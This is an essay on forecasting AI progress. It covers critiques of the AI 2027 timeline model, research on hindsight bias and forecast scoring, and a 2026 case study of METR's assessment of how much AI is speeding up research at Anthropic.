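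On that curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1), whatever its starting length. The table shows how much the result depends on the 10 percent. It assumes 2,000 working hours a year and leaves out the forecast's separate allowance for AI speeding up research.

| Each doubling takes | Time to reach 1.5 months | Time to reach 10 years | Time to become infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
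| As long as the last | 45 months | 73 months | Never |
| 5 percent less time | 36 months | 51 months | 90 months |
| 10 percent less time | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. With a constant doubling time, this difference adds 28 months to the forecast, but on the team's curve it adds only about eight. Two forecasters could therefore disagree greatly about what a superhuman coder needs and still get similar dates, mostly because they used the same curve. The original model treated the 10 percent as certain, so its range of results left out one of the main sources of uncertainty.

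titotal then fitted this kind of curve and a different accelerating curve to METR's data. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal also drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, that put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The critique doesn't establish that a date in 2027 was wrong, and titotal endorsed none of the six. It does show that the data available in 2025 couldn't choose between them, so much of the forecast's precision came from the team's judgement.

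Some of the problems were in the presentation. A graph the team had shared as *AI 2027*'s prediction did not come from the model. The more complicated method appeared to rest on a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen. Lifland replied that the fitted curve had informed those dates, and agreed that the team should have explained this more clearly. Readers who took the graphs for straightforward extrapolation had good reason to feel misled, even if nobody had meant to mislead them.

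The team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and later published a longer reply. According to the reply, the team corrected the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few it found itself. These corrections moved Lifland's median in the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to about 30 percent. Fixing the errors titotal had identified accounted directly for nine months of the delay.

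Kokotajlo's median also moved, to 2028. Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, attributes this to events since publication, while Lifland attributes much of it to the team's own modelling.

The team and titotal still disagree about the accelerating curve. The team now thinks it should have given such curves more weight. It argues that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling can never produce. titotal replies that the original curve would eventually take the horizon from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks, too little time for computing power, data or staff to change much. The team's argument makes it plausible that doublings will get faster at some point, but doesn't show that they had begun to in 2025 or that 10 percent was the right rate.

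The scenario's main events depend on this condition, so a fall from 55 to 30 percent is large. But 30 percent is still high enough to justify planning for those events, if one accepts the rest of the model. The team argues that publishing an imperfect model is justified because the alternative is intuition alone. That is reasonable as long as readers can see how much the model relies on intuition, but in the first version they often couldn't.

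*AI 2027* is more probable without its decorative details. Lifland says the team tried to choose the most likely option for the most important points, such as the timing and whether the AI systems are misaligned, and then filled in details it knew were improbable. He recalls giving the AI systems' particular goals a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. Showing that one of those details is unlikely therefore doesn't refute the whole scenario.

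The two endings are a weaker safeguard than they seem. Lifland says the team included both partly because a single ending might have made it look too confident. But the story divides in October 2027, months after the superhuman coder arrives. The endings show how people might respond to the jump, but there is no equally detailed version of 2027 without one. titotal's *Slopworld*, a scenario about mediocre AI, comes closer to that alternative, though titotal says it is not a forecast.

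Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, argues in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* that the single path does harm. She thinks the smooth story and the team's emphasis on its forecasting record make the near future look inevitable to people who haven't thought much about AI. She found it hard to connect particular claims with the research behind them. She also objects to showing readers one definite path and then saying it is very uncertain, because by then the path has already influenced them. Yet she thinks the story becomes too much like science fiction to convince many people. Both reactions are possible, since different readers may make opposite mistakes.

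Kokotajlo accepts that a detailed scenario can create an illusion of certainty. He wants other people to add branches, which he hopes will weaken the illusion (*forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*). He also says that most readers don't seem to treat the scenario as certain. Neither he nor Huang offers measurements, though the effect would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could ask people to estimate the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, have some of them read *AI 2027* and others an equally detailed story without a jump, and then ask everyone again.

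## Why a jump seems inevitable once it has happened

A detailed story can make a jump seem more likely, even to readers who know that the ending is only a guess. After a real jump, people know the outcome, and this changes how they judge everything that came before it. Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in the early 1970s and started a field of research. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, count more than 800 scholarly papers on the subject.

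### One war with four endings

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The passage contains reasons to expect either side to win. For example, the Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raiding tactics. The British officers learned caution, but only "after sharp reverses".

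One group of students read only this passage. Four other groups read it with an added sentence saying how the conflict had ended, and each group was given a different outcome. The British won, so the sentence was false for three of those groups. Fischhoff then asked everyone how likely each of the four outcomes had been, based on the passage.

| Outcome | Average probability from students who read no ending | Average probability from students who read that this outcome had happened |
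|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. Altogether he made 24 comparisons like the four in the table, and in every one, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. The less likely an outcome had seemed, the more its odds rose. But only about 2 percent of the students who had read an ending gave it a probability of 100 percent, so most still thought events could have gone another way.

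The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the relevance of the officers' hard-won caution on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.28 among students who read no ending, 5.78 among those who read that the British had won, and 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Presumably a British victory makes the officers' caution look like a step towards winning rather than a minor detail.

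Fischhoff (1974), in *Hindsight*, gives an example of a fact that seems important whatever happens next, but whose meaning depends on the outcome. Carl Bowles, a convicted murderer, was a model prisoner in Oregon until he ran away while out on an overnight pass. His good behaviour would have shown that he deserved the pass if he had come back, but after he escaped it looked like part of a plan. Similarly, several years of steady AI progress can look like a reason to expect more of the same, but after a jump they can look like the period when the conditions for it were building up.

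### Trying to ignore the ending

Fischhoff next tested whether people could ignore the ending. He gave 80 other students the same stories, each with an ending, and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing what had happened. On average, they still gave the reported outcome 9.2 points more than students who hadn't known the ending. That is only slightly less than the earlier 10.8, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Their ratings of the facts also reflected the endings.

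The Gurkha story was an exception. The average increase across its four endings was only about one point, and Fischhoff could suggest no reason except sampling error. The effect can differ a lot from one event to another, so subtracting ten points from every judgement would not reliably correct for hindsight.

Another 94 students guessed what probabilities other students, who didn't know the ending, had given. This task is more like reviewing an old forecast. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for that outcome than those who had not. They seem to have assumed that other people would foresee what they themselves saw only after reading the ending.

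### Remembering one's own forecast

In 1972, students at two Israeli universities estimated the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes of President Nixon's visit to China, such as a meeting with Mao. Some of them, or other students, did the same for his visit to the Soviet Union. Fischhoff and Beyth later asked the students, without warning, to reproduce their original probabilities and to say which events they thought had taken place (*I Knew It Would Happen*, 1974).

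About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened. The share was 67 percent when the second questionnaire came two weeks after the forecast, and 84 percent when it came three to six months after. According to the lines Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers, a student who had given an event a 50 percent chance would typically remember about 73 percent if the event seemed to have happened, and about 39 percent if it didn't.

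Remembering their forecasts this way kept the students from noticing that they had been surprised. Of the events they had originally given no chance, 10 percent happened, as far as they knew. But they remembered giving hardly any of the events that happened a probability below 30 percent. They therefore had little reason to think they should change how they forecast.

Fischhoff and Beyth describe how misremembering a forecast can lead to poor preparation. Suppose someone gives an event a 30 percent chance, is caught unprepared when it happens, and later remembers having said 50 percent. The natural lesson is to prepare better for events with a 50 percent chance. If another event they give 30 percent then happens, they will be just as unprepared.

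### How large and how reliable is the effect?

Psychologists often report such differences as an effect size called d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers (the standard deviation). If both groups' answers follow bell curves with the same spread, d determines the chance that a random person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than a random person who doesn't. With no hindsight bias, that chance would be 50 percent.

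Two meta-analyses found hindsight bias of about the same size. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. With groups of equal size, this corresponds to a d of about 0.35. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, found a d of 0.39 across 95 studies.

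Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's original work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) used 890 participants to repeat the experiment in which students had to ignore the ending, and found a larger effect than either meta-analysis did. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12 across all their comparisons.

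| Evidence | Size | d | Chance that the person who knows the outcome gives the higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen-Szalanski and Willham | 122 studies | about 0.35 | 60% |
| Guilbault and colleagues | 95 studies | 0.39 | 61% |
| Chen and colleagues | 890 people | 0.60 | 66% |
| Seda and colleagues | 431 people | 0.12 | 53% |

The other failed replication in the database is a 2024 study by Pinto. Its title is so similar to that of the study by Seda and colleagues that the two may not be independent. Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment in which people judged the results of scientific studies, and found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT. Hindsight bias therefore seems real but moderate on average, and many people show none in any given test.

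The size of the bias after a jump in AI is hard to estimate. Both meta-analyses found larger effects for general-knowledge questions than for other material, and Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral outcomes. Both findings suggest that the bias might be weaker for a real jump. But people in the laboratory read one sentence about the outcome, while people who live through a jump may read about its causes for months, which could strengthen the bias.

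### Misremembered, inevitable or foreseeable

Researchers now divide hindsight bias into three parts, and a person can show one without the others. Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster gave a jump a 10 percent chance of happening, and it happened in 2027. The forecaster might remember having said 25 percent, which is memory distortion. They might also think that the jump had to happen, given how much developers were spending, which is perceived inevitability, a belief about the world. Or they might think, "I could see it coming", which is inflated foreseeability, a belief about their own insight.

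*Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021) measured all three components of hindsight bias (memory distortion, foreseeability and inevitability) in an experiment with 91 people. Participants listened to everyday stories and, before hearing the end, rated how the situation would turn out, how well they could foresee this, and how far it was already determined. After hearing the end, they recalled their expectations and rated foreseeability and inevitability again. Their memories had shifted towards the outcomes, but they rated the outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before. A study that measured only these ratings would have found the opposite of hindsight bias.

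Roese and Vohs explain that a better causal story mainly makes an outcome seem more inevitable. Memory depends more on a simpler process, in which learning the outcome strengthens whatever fits it. In one study they describe, people who learned that a company's shares had risen or fallen mostly thought of reasons for the change they had been told about.

Surprise can strengthen or weaken hindsight bias. A surprising outcome makes people look for an explanation. If they find one that removes the surprise, the outcome can seem even more inevitable than an unsurprising one would. If they don't, they stay surprised, which makes it hard to believe they saw the outcome coming, and they may judge it less foreseeable than they did before the event. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, call the effects of surprise quite complex, so this account probably leaves something out.

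Surprise may also counter hindsight bias in memory. One group of students who recalled their Nixon forecasts after several months tended to remember probabilities higher than they had actually given for events they thought had not happened, the reverse of the usual bias. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that the visits had achieved less than many people expected, and that the students remembered their surprise.

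People may think that an event was bound to happen and also that nobody could have foreseen it. Hartmut Blank and Steffen Nestler found this combination after Leipzig failed in its bid to host the Olympic Games. The two beliefs are compatible, since a jump in AI capability might follow almost automatically from a method that only a dozen employees of one company knew about.

Hindsight bias also depends on a person's own part in the event. In a study of layoffs at a factory, workers who had lost their jobs showed less hindsight bias than those who had kept them. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who had some control over a bad outcome avoid blame by saying that they couldn't have seen it coming, while bystanders enjoy feeling that they knew. After a harmful jump in AI capability, its developer might therefore call it unforeseeable while outside commentators call it obvious, even if both had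 the same information beforehand.

### Learning from a jump

People should still learn from a jump. Suppose a forecaster thinks two models of AI progress are equally likely to be right: a "breakthrough" model that gives a 40 percent chance of a jump next year, and a "steady" model that gives 4 percent. The foresight estimate, the probability the forecaster should give before the outcome is known, is the average of the two, or 22 percent.

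Then the jump happens. Out of 1,000 cases like this one, the breakthrough model is right in 500, and a jump follows in 200 of those. The steady model is right in the other 500, and a jump follows in 20. The breakthrough model is therefore right in 200 of the 220 cases with a jump, or 91 percent. If the chance of a similar jump under each model stays the same the following year, the new estimate is 0.91 × 40 plus 0.09 × 4, or about 37 percent.

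The forecaster is right to raise the estimate for next time from 22 to 37 percent. But the extra 15 points come entirely from seeing the jump, so the forecaster would be wrong to claim to have held 37 percent beforehand, or to criticise a colleague for not having held it.

The increase in this example is larger than the average of 10.8 points in Fischhoff's first experiment, so a large change after an outcome is not enough to show bias. Fischhoff accepts that some of the change he found could be justified, since a reader might learn something about mountain warfare from a Gurkha victory. He and Beyth also give the example of drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, replacing each ball before the next draw. After two red balls and two blue ones, the chance that the fifth is blue is 50 percent. If it turns out blue, one should now believe the chance was somewhat higher.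 Laplace's rule of succession, used earlier to set a prior, gives 57 percent.

"How likely was the jump?" can mean how likely it seemed on the evidence available then, which is 22 percent in the example, or how likely such a jump is given everything we know now, which is 37 percent. A person who says 37 percent may simply have understood the question in the second way. The strongest evidence of bias comes from two questions whose answers researchers can check. One is what people said in December, which has a single correct answer. The other is what they would have said without knowing the outcome, which researchers can check, at least on average, by asking people who don't know it.

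Checking whether a forecaster's later estimate is higher than their original models allow can help to tell learning from bias. In this example, no amount of evidence can justify an estimate above 40 percent, because neither model gives a higher chance. A forecaster who looks back and says the jump was 70 percent likely must be using a new model, and should be able to say what it is.

Readers can also check whether the forecaster lowers the estimate after a year without a jump, just as the absence of an early sign should lower it. In this example, after a quiet year, the probability of the breakthrough model would fall to about 38 percent, and the estimated chance of a jump the following year would fall to about 18 percent. The estimates of 37 percent after a jump and 18 percent after a quiet year average 22 percent when weighted by the chance of each outcome.

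### Why explaining is easier than predicting

In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that people can explain events they could not have predicted, and he used paresis as an example. Paresis, a form of brain damage, develops only in people who have had syphilis for years without treatment. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by pointing to the syphilis, but couldn't have predicted it, because few people with untreated syphilis develop paresis.

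Suppose 5 percent of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, or 50 out of 1,000. A doctor who studies those 50 finds syphilis in every one of them, so the connection looks perfect. But if the same doctor had met all 1,000 beforehand, predicting that none of them would develop paresis would have led to the fewest mistakes.

Tracing a jump back to the promising papers before it can mislead people. Fischhoff compares working backwards from an outcome to solving a maze from the exit, which can hide the wrong turnings that someone starting at the entrance would have faced. Roese and Vohs cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who observed that people thinking about the future can see that many causes might lead to many outcomes, but when they look back from one outcome, they often settle on one cause.

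Carl Hempel, another philosopher, disagreed with Scriven. In 1948 he and Paul Oppenheim had argued that an explanation is adequate only if its facts would have let someone predict the event. He therefore denied that syphilis explains paresis. Buying a ticket is likewise necessary for winning the lottery, but it doesn't explain why someone won, because the losers bought tickets too.

Part of the disagreement disappears if we ask which cases the explanation is meant to distinguish. Syphilis explains why a patient has paresis and a healthy neighbour does not, but it doesn't explain why another patient with syphilis is free of it. Similarly, a huge computing budget may explain why a jump happened at a leading AI company rather than a small university, but it doesn't explain why the jump came in 2027 rather than 2026, when the budget was also huge, or why it didn't happen at a rival that spent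 just as much.

Hempel's standard is probably too strict for explanations in general, since it would rule out many that doctors and historians reasonably give. But it is the right standard for judging forecasters. Someone who says that certain facts should have led a forecaster to expect a jump should show that those facts made the jump likely beforehand, not just that they were present.

### What contemporaries thought was important

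Historians have more time and evidence than most people who look back at an event, so their judgments can be used to test how well contemporaries recognise what will matter later. Joseph Risi and colleagues ran such a test in *Predicting history* (2019), using about two million cables that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged between 1973 and 1979. They inferred how important officials thought each cable was from information such as its urgency and secrecy level. They measured its later importance by whether government historians included it in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official record of American foreign policy.

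The officials' judgements poorly predicted which cables the historians would choose. Most of the cables that seemed important at the time never appeared in the official record, and many that did appear had attracted little attention. Risi and colleagues also trained machine-learning models to predict the historians' choices. The models correctly identified some of the chosen cables, but they selected far too many others and still missed many that the historians chose.

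One reason is that historic cables are rare. Suppose that one cable in 1,000 becomes historic, and that officials mark half of these as important but only 5 percent of the rest. (These figures are assumptions, not the study's.) Out of a million cables, officials mark 500 that become historic and 49,950 that do not. A historian who looks only at the 1,000 historic cables finds that officials noticed half of them, which seems a decent record and makes the other half look like negligence. But an official who looks at the marked cables at the time is reading a set in which about 99 out of 100 will not become historic.

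The study is limited because a cable's place in the official record depends on what historians find interesting and what the government agrees to release. But the problem of rare successes also applies to AI, where the crucial paper before a jump is one of many.

### What reduces the bias

Blank and colleagues report that warning people about hindsight bias has had only limited success, and Fischhoff reached a similar conclusion in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025). Training people to judge their own abilities may not help either. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026), 399 people remembered their confidence before a task as closer to their actual performance than it had been, with an effect of 0.36. The training made no significant difference to this memory error.

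Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people familiar with the task. But Roese and Vohs report that Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no relationship between expertise and the bias.

The method with the best support is to explain how things could have turned out differently. In an experiment from 1988, physicians read about a patient's symptoms and learned which of several diagnoses was correct. Some of them had to give a reason why each of the diagnoses might have been true. They showed less hindsight bias than the others, though still some. For a jump in AI, a reviewer could explain how the same papers and budgets might have led to a slowdown. (A premortem asks for a similar effort before the outcome.)

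Thinking of two or three ways events could have gone differently is probably enough to reduce hindsight bias. People who had to think of ten showed more hindsight bias than people who had to think of two. Thinking of ten is hard, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome was realistic. The effect disappeared when researchers led them to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

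The average benefit of such methods is unclear. Roese and Vohs call considering alternatives consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. The two claims can both be true if many of those studies used methods that don't work, such as warnings. Still, a reviewer shouldn't assume that considering a few alternatives has removed the bias.

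The order in which people make their judgements may also matter. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which people judged how likely an outcome had been, once with hindsight and once as if they didn't know the outcome, in either order. Two weeks later, they tried again to judge it as if they didn't know. Those who had made the hindsight judgement last gave the true outcome an average likelihood of 63 percent, compared with 54 percent for those who had made it first. If this holds more widely, a review meeting should probably end by returning to what people could have known beforehand.

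A written record can correct misremembered forecasts, but only if people go back and read it. Fischhoff and Beyth studied students who had written down probabilities before Nixon's visits but couldn't consult them later. These students showed about as much bias as students who had never made a forecast and only imagined what they would have said.

Records may do less to reduce the other parts of the bias. A forecaster who reads "10 percent" in an old file can still think that the jump was inevitable and that 10 percent was a stupid answer. Scientists keep a similar record when they preregister a study, publishing their hypotheses and methods before they collect the data. Many hoped this would protect against hindsight bias. Rubin, who writes about research methods, quotes Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), who found no support for this in what they call the first empirical test of the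 idea. They now suspect that researchers have overestimated how general hindsight bias is. If the scientists in their sample had little of it to begin with, preregistration could not have reduced it much, and the result would not show whether records help people who have just lived through a jump.

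## Reviewing a forecast after the event

A reviewer who starts by asking "Why did nobody see this coming?" assumes that the event happened and that somebody could have foreseen it. The reviewer should check both assumptions before anyone looks for explanations.

Whether a jump happened depends on the rule the forecaster wrote down beforehand. Suppose the rule required a single release at least a year ahead of the ECI trend, and the best release of the year was 11 months ahead. By that rule no jump occurred, even if newspapers widely reported one. The reviewer may decide that a year was a poor threshold and use a different one for the next forecast, but changing it for this one would mean choosing the threshold after seeing the result.

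The reviewer then finds the original forecast and copies out its date and exactly what it predicted. People remember a number long after they forget what it measured. They also quote one another, so a figure in a news story may be a model's output, a personal guess or a reporter's rounding of either.

The reviewer then lists what was knowable, noting when each item became available and to whom. A company's staff may have seen a benchmark score months before the public did, and it would be unfair to blame an outsider for ignoring it. The list should also include evidence that pointed to a different outcome. Scoring the forecast is worthwhile only once this list is complete.

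### Two ways to score a probability

The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. If a jump happens, a forecaster who gave it 4 percent scores (1 − 0.04)², or about 0.92, and one who gave it 20 percent scores 0.64.

The logarithmic score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is measured in bits, and lower is again better. The same two forecasters score 4.6 and 2.3 bits. Each bit of difference represents a doubling of the probability given to the outcome, so the difference of 2.3 bits means that the second forecaster gave it five times the probability that the first did.

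Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20 percent and reports it expects an average Brier score of 0.16. Reporting 4 percent instead would raise the expected score to 0.19, and reporting 50 percent would raise it to 0.25.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for small probabilities. If a jump happens, forecasts of 1 and 4 percent get similar Brier scores, 0.98 and 0.92, but their logarithmic scores are 6.6 and 4.6 bits. That makes the logarithmic score more useful for rare events. But a single forecast of zero percent for something that happens gives an infinite logarithmic score, which later successes can't offset.

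Evidence that favours the second forecaster by five to one is weaker than it sounds. If a reviewer thought beforehand that the two forecasters were equally likely to have the better method, the second one's chance rises from 50 to 83 percent. But if the reviewer had favoured the first forecaster by ten to one because of a long and excellent record, the first is still ahead by two to one.

The comparison can also reverse once the reviewer includes forecast jumps that never happened. Suppose three forecasters each answer ten similar questions, always with the same probability, and one of the ten jumps happens.

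| Probability given each time | Score on the jump that happened | Score on each jump that didn't | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.92 (4.6 bits) | 0.002 (0.06 bits) | 0.94 (5.2 bits) |
| 20% | 0.64 (2.3 bits) | 0.04 (0.32 bits) | 1.00 (5.2 bits) |
| 95% | 0.003 (0.07 bits) | 0.90 (4.3 bits) | 8.1 (39 bits) |

The pundit who always says 95 percent looks very good if we count only the question where the jump happened. Over all ten questions, the pundit does much worse than the other two forecasters, who are about equally good. Jumps came 10 percent of the time, so one of those two was too low and the other too high. Anyone who reviews only the surprises will keep favoring the pundit.

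Forecasts without numbers are hard to score. *METR Time Horizons* called its predicted slowdown "likely". If no slowdown comes by the end of 2027, the Brier score is 0.30 if "likely" meant 55 percent and 0.81 if it meant 90 percent. The reviewer can ask the author which probability was meant, but by then the author will know the outcome, which may influence the reply.

### Bad luck or a bad model?

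A reviewer with a long enough record of forecasts can check the probabilities by counting how many of the events happened. A forecaster who gives 4 percent to each of 25 independent events should expect one of them to happen. Two would not be surprising, but four or more would happen less than 2 percent of the time if the probabilities were right, so the forecaster's method would probably be at fault. This calculation requires the events to be independent, and events in AI rarely are.

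With only one event, the reviewer has to examine the steps in the forecast. The event tree for a tenfold rise in the time horizon is consistent with a rise that came because developers had suitable training tasks and the training worked, a step to which the writer gave 40 percent. But the tree was wrong if the rise came through a route it left out, even if its total of 20 percent scored reasonably well.

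It also helps to check what else the forecast implied. A model that gives a low probability to a big speed-up in November usually implies a range of likely results for May and August too. Luck is a reasonable explanation if the earlier results fitted the forecast and only the last was far off, but not if the forecast was too low every time, by a growing amount.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

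A real case is much messier. On 5 November 2026, METR published its investigation into how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Several people had made numerical estimates of closely related quantities in the months before, and those estimates can be scored.

METR's staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October. According to the extracts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, headcounts, staff surveys and counts of code. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

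The speed-up of 1.9 times comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. It compares how fast scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before then, and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall factor of about two (1.3 to 3) is also based on the interviews and the internal data.

Staff gave a much larger figure in informal Slack polls. Users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

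METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration is the least reliable of the main numbers. Ruling out faster growth in training compute still leaves many other possible causes besides AI. METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Outsiders can't check the 80 percent because of Anthropic's redactions. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it. That's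 a fair reason for the redactions, but a reviewer still has to treat the 80 percent as the opinion of well-informed people rather than a published result.

uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints the opening of METR's report in German. METR says its estimate of the pace of progress could be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make any later rate look fast. It could be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months. METR had considered a marked acceleration surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to double the pace.

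### A step, an acceleration, or one company catching up

METR's result is not a jump under the earlier rule, which applies to a single release. At 1.9 times the old rate, a year of releases puts Anthropic about 11 months ahead of the old trend, but that lead builds up over several models.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart in several ways and found that a step at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. The points for unreleased models are evidence against a step alone, but dprkay suspects that two of them are other versions of models Anthropic had already released. If so, those two points add less independent evidence than points from separate models would.

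nostalgebraist (2024) gave a more troublesome reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page started that year and still being updated after METR's report. The ECI frontier began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when developers started training models to reason at length. On this account, the speed-up came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

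If this is right, the overall frontier followed OpenAI while OpenAI was ahead and Anthropic after Anthropic overtook it, and did not accelerate twice. By May 2026, Todd had noticed something similar in revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If OpenAI's grows 3.5-fold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold when Anthropic has a tenth of it and 6.8-fold when Anthropic has half, even though neither company's growth has sped up.

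nostalgebraist's explanation and METR's 80 percent are hard to combine. If Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025 for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research, and has stayed constant since, then AI can account for most of the extra speed today only if the original cause has faded by about the same amount. That could happen, since gains from a new training method often run out. But it would be a coincidence, and the redacted evidence may be what persuaded METR that it isn't one.

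Another year of data should help show whether Anthropic's pace changed once or is still accelerating. dprkay puts its recent pace at about 29 AECI points a year. A single change of slope implies a gain of roughly 29 points over the next 12 months. If AI research assistance keeps speeding up progress, and we assume the pace doubles smoothly over those 12 months, the gain is about 42. A forecaster who wants to settle the question should write down both numbers now.

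### Who had forecast it?

The earlier statements use "speed-up" in several different senses. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, on standard economic assumptions and provided the new code was as good as the old. Not all his colleagues agreed. Redwood Research's earlier *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what a fourfold productivity gain could mean, in response to a previous Anthropic figure from the Mythos Preview system card. One possible meaning is that the AI systems are as useful to the company as having each technical employee do four hours of work for every hour.

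Because experiments remain a bottleneck, making researchers more productive speeds up progress by a smaller factor. If we roughly assume that the pace of progress rises with the square root of research labour, labour that is 1.7 times as productive makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. For progress to be 1.7 times as fast, labour would have to be almost three times as productive.

In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) mentioned a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that AI made research labour at AI companies 1.7 times as productive. In November, the AI Futures Project calculated that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. A reviewer who confused labour productivity with overall progress could wrongly take the second figure as confirming Greenblatt's estimate.

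| Date in 2026 | Source | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Kwa | More than 2 | A researcher's total output |
| August | Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's median | 2 | Speed of coding |
| August | Greenblatt, private estimate | 1.7 | All research labour |
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Less than 2 | Effect of AI on the speed of its research |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 | Speed-up at Anthropic |
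| November | METR | About 2 (1.3 to 3) | Progress on well-specified tasks, from all causes |

Greenblatt forecast 1.15 to 1.3 for progress itself over the year. A reviewer can't score a range unless the forecaster also said how likely the outcome was to fall outside it. The top of this range meets the bottom of the range METR considers plausible, so the forecast looks too low but can't be ruled out.

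A summary can omit the uncertainty in an estimate, as Anthropic's public report did in August. In it, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that it might plausibly have passed 2 overall. Someone with a central estimate of 1.9 could reasonably give a 40 percent chance to more than 2 (the percentage is assumed), but the public wording excluded that possibility. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and judged that the public report understated the acceleration.

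In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What Kokotajlo's 4 percent referred to

After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the outcome had been unlikely under their model. Even the most aggressive of its August distributions, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given a probability of less than 4 percent to a speed-up of at least 1.7 in November.

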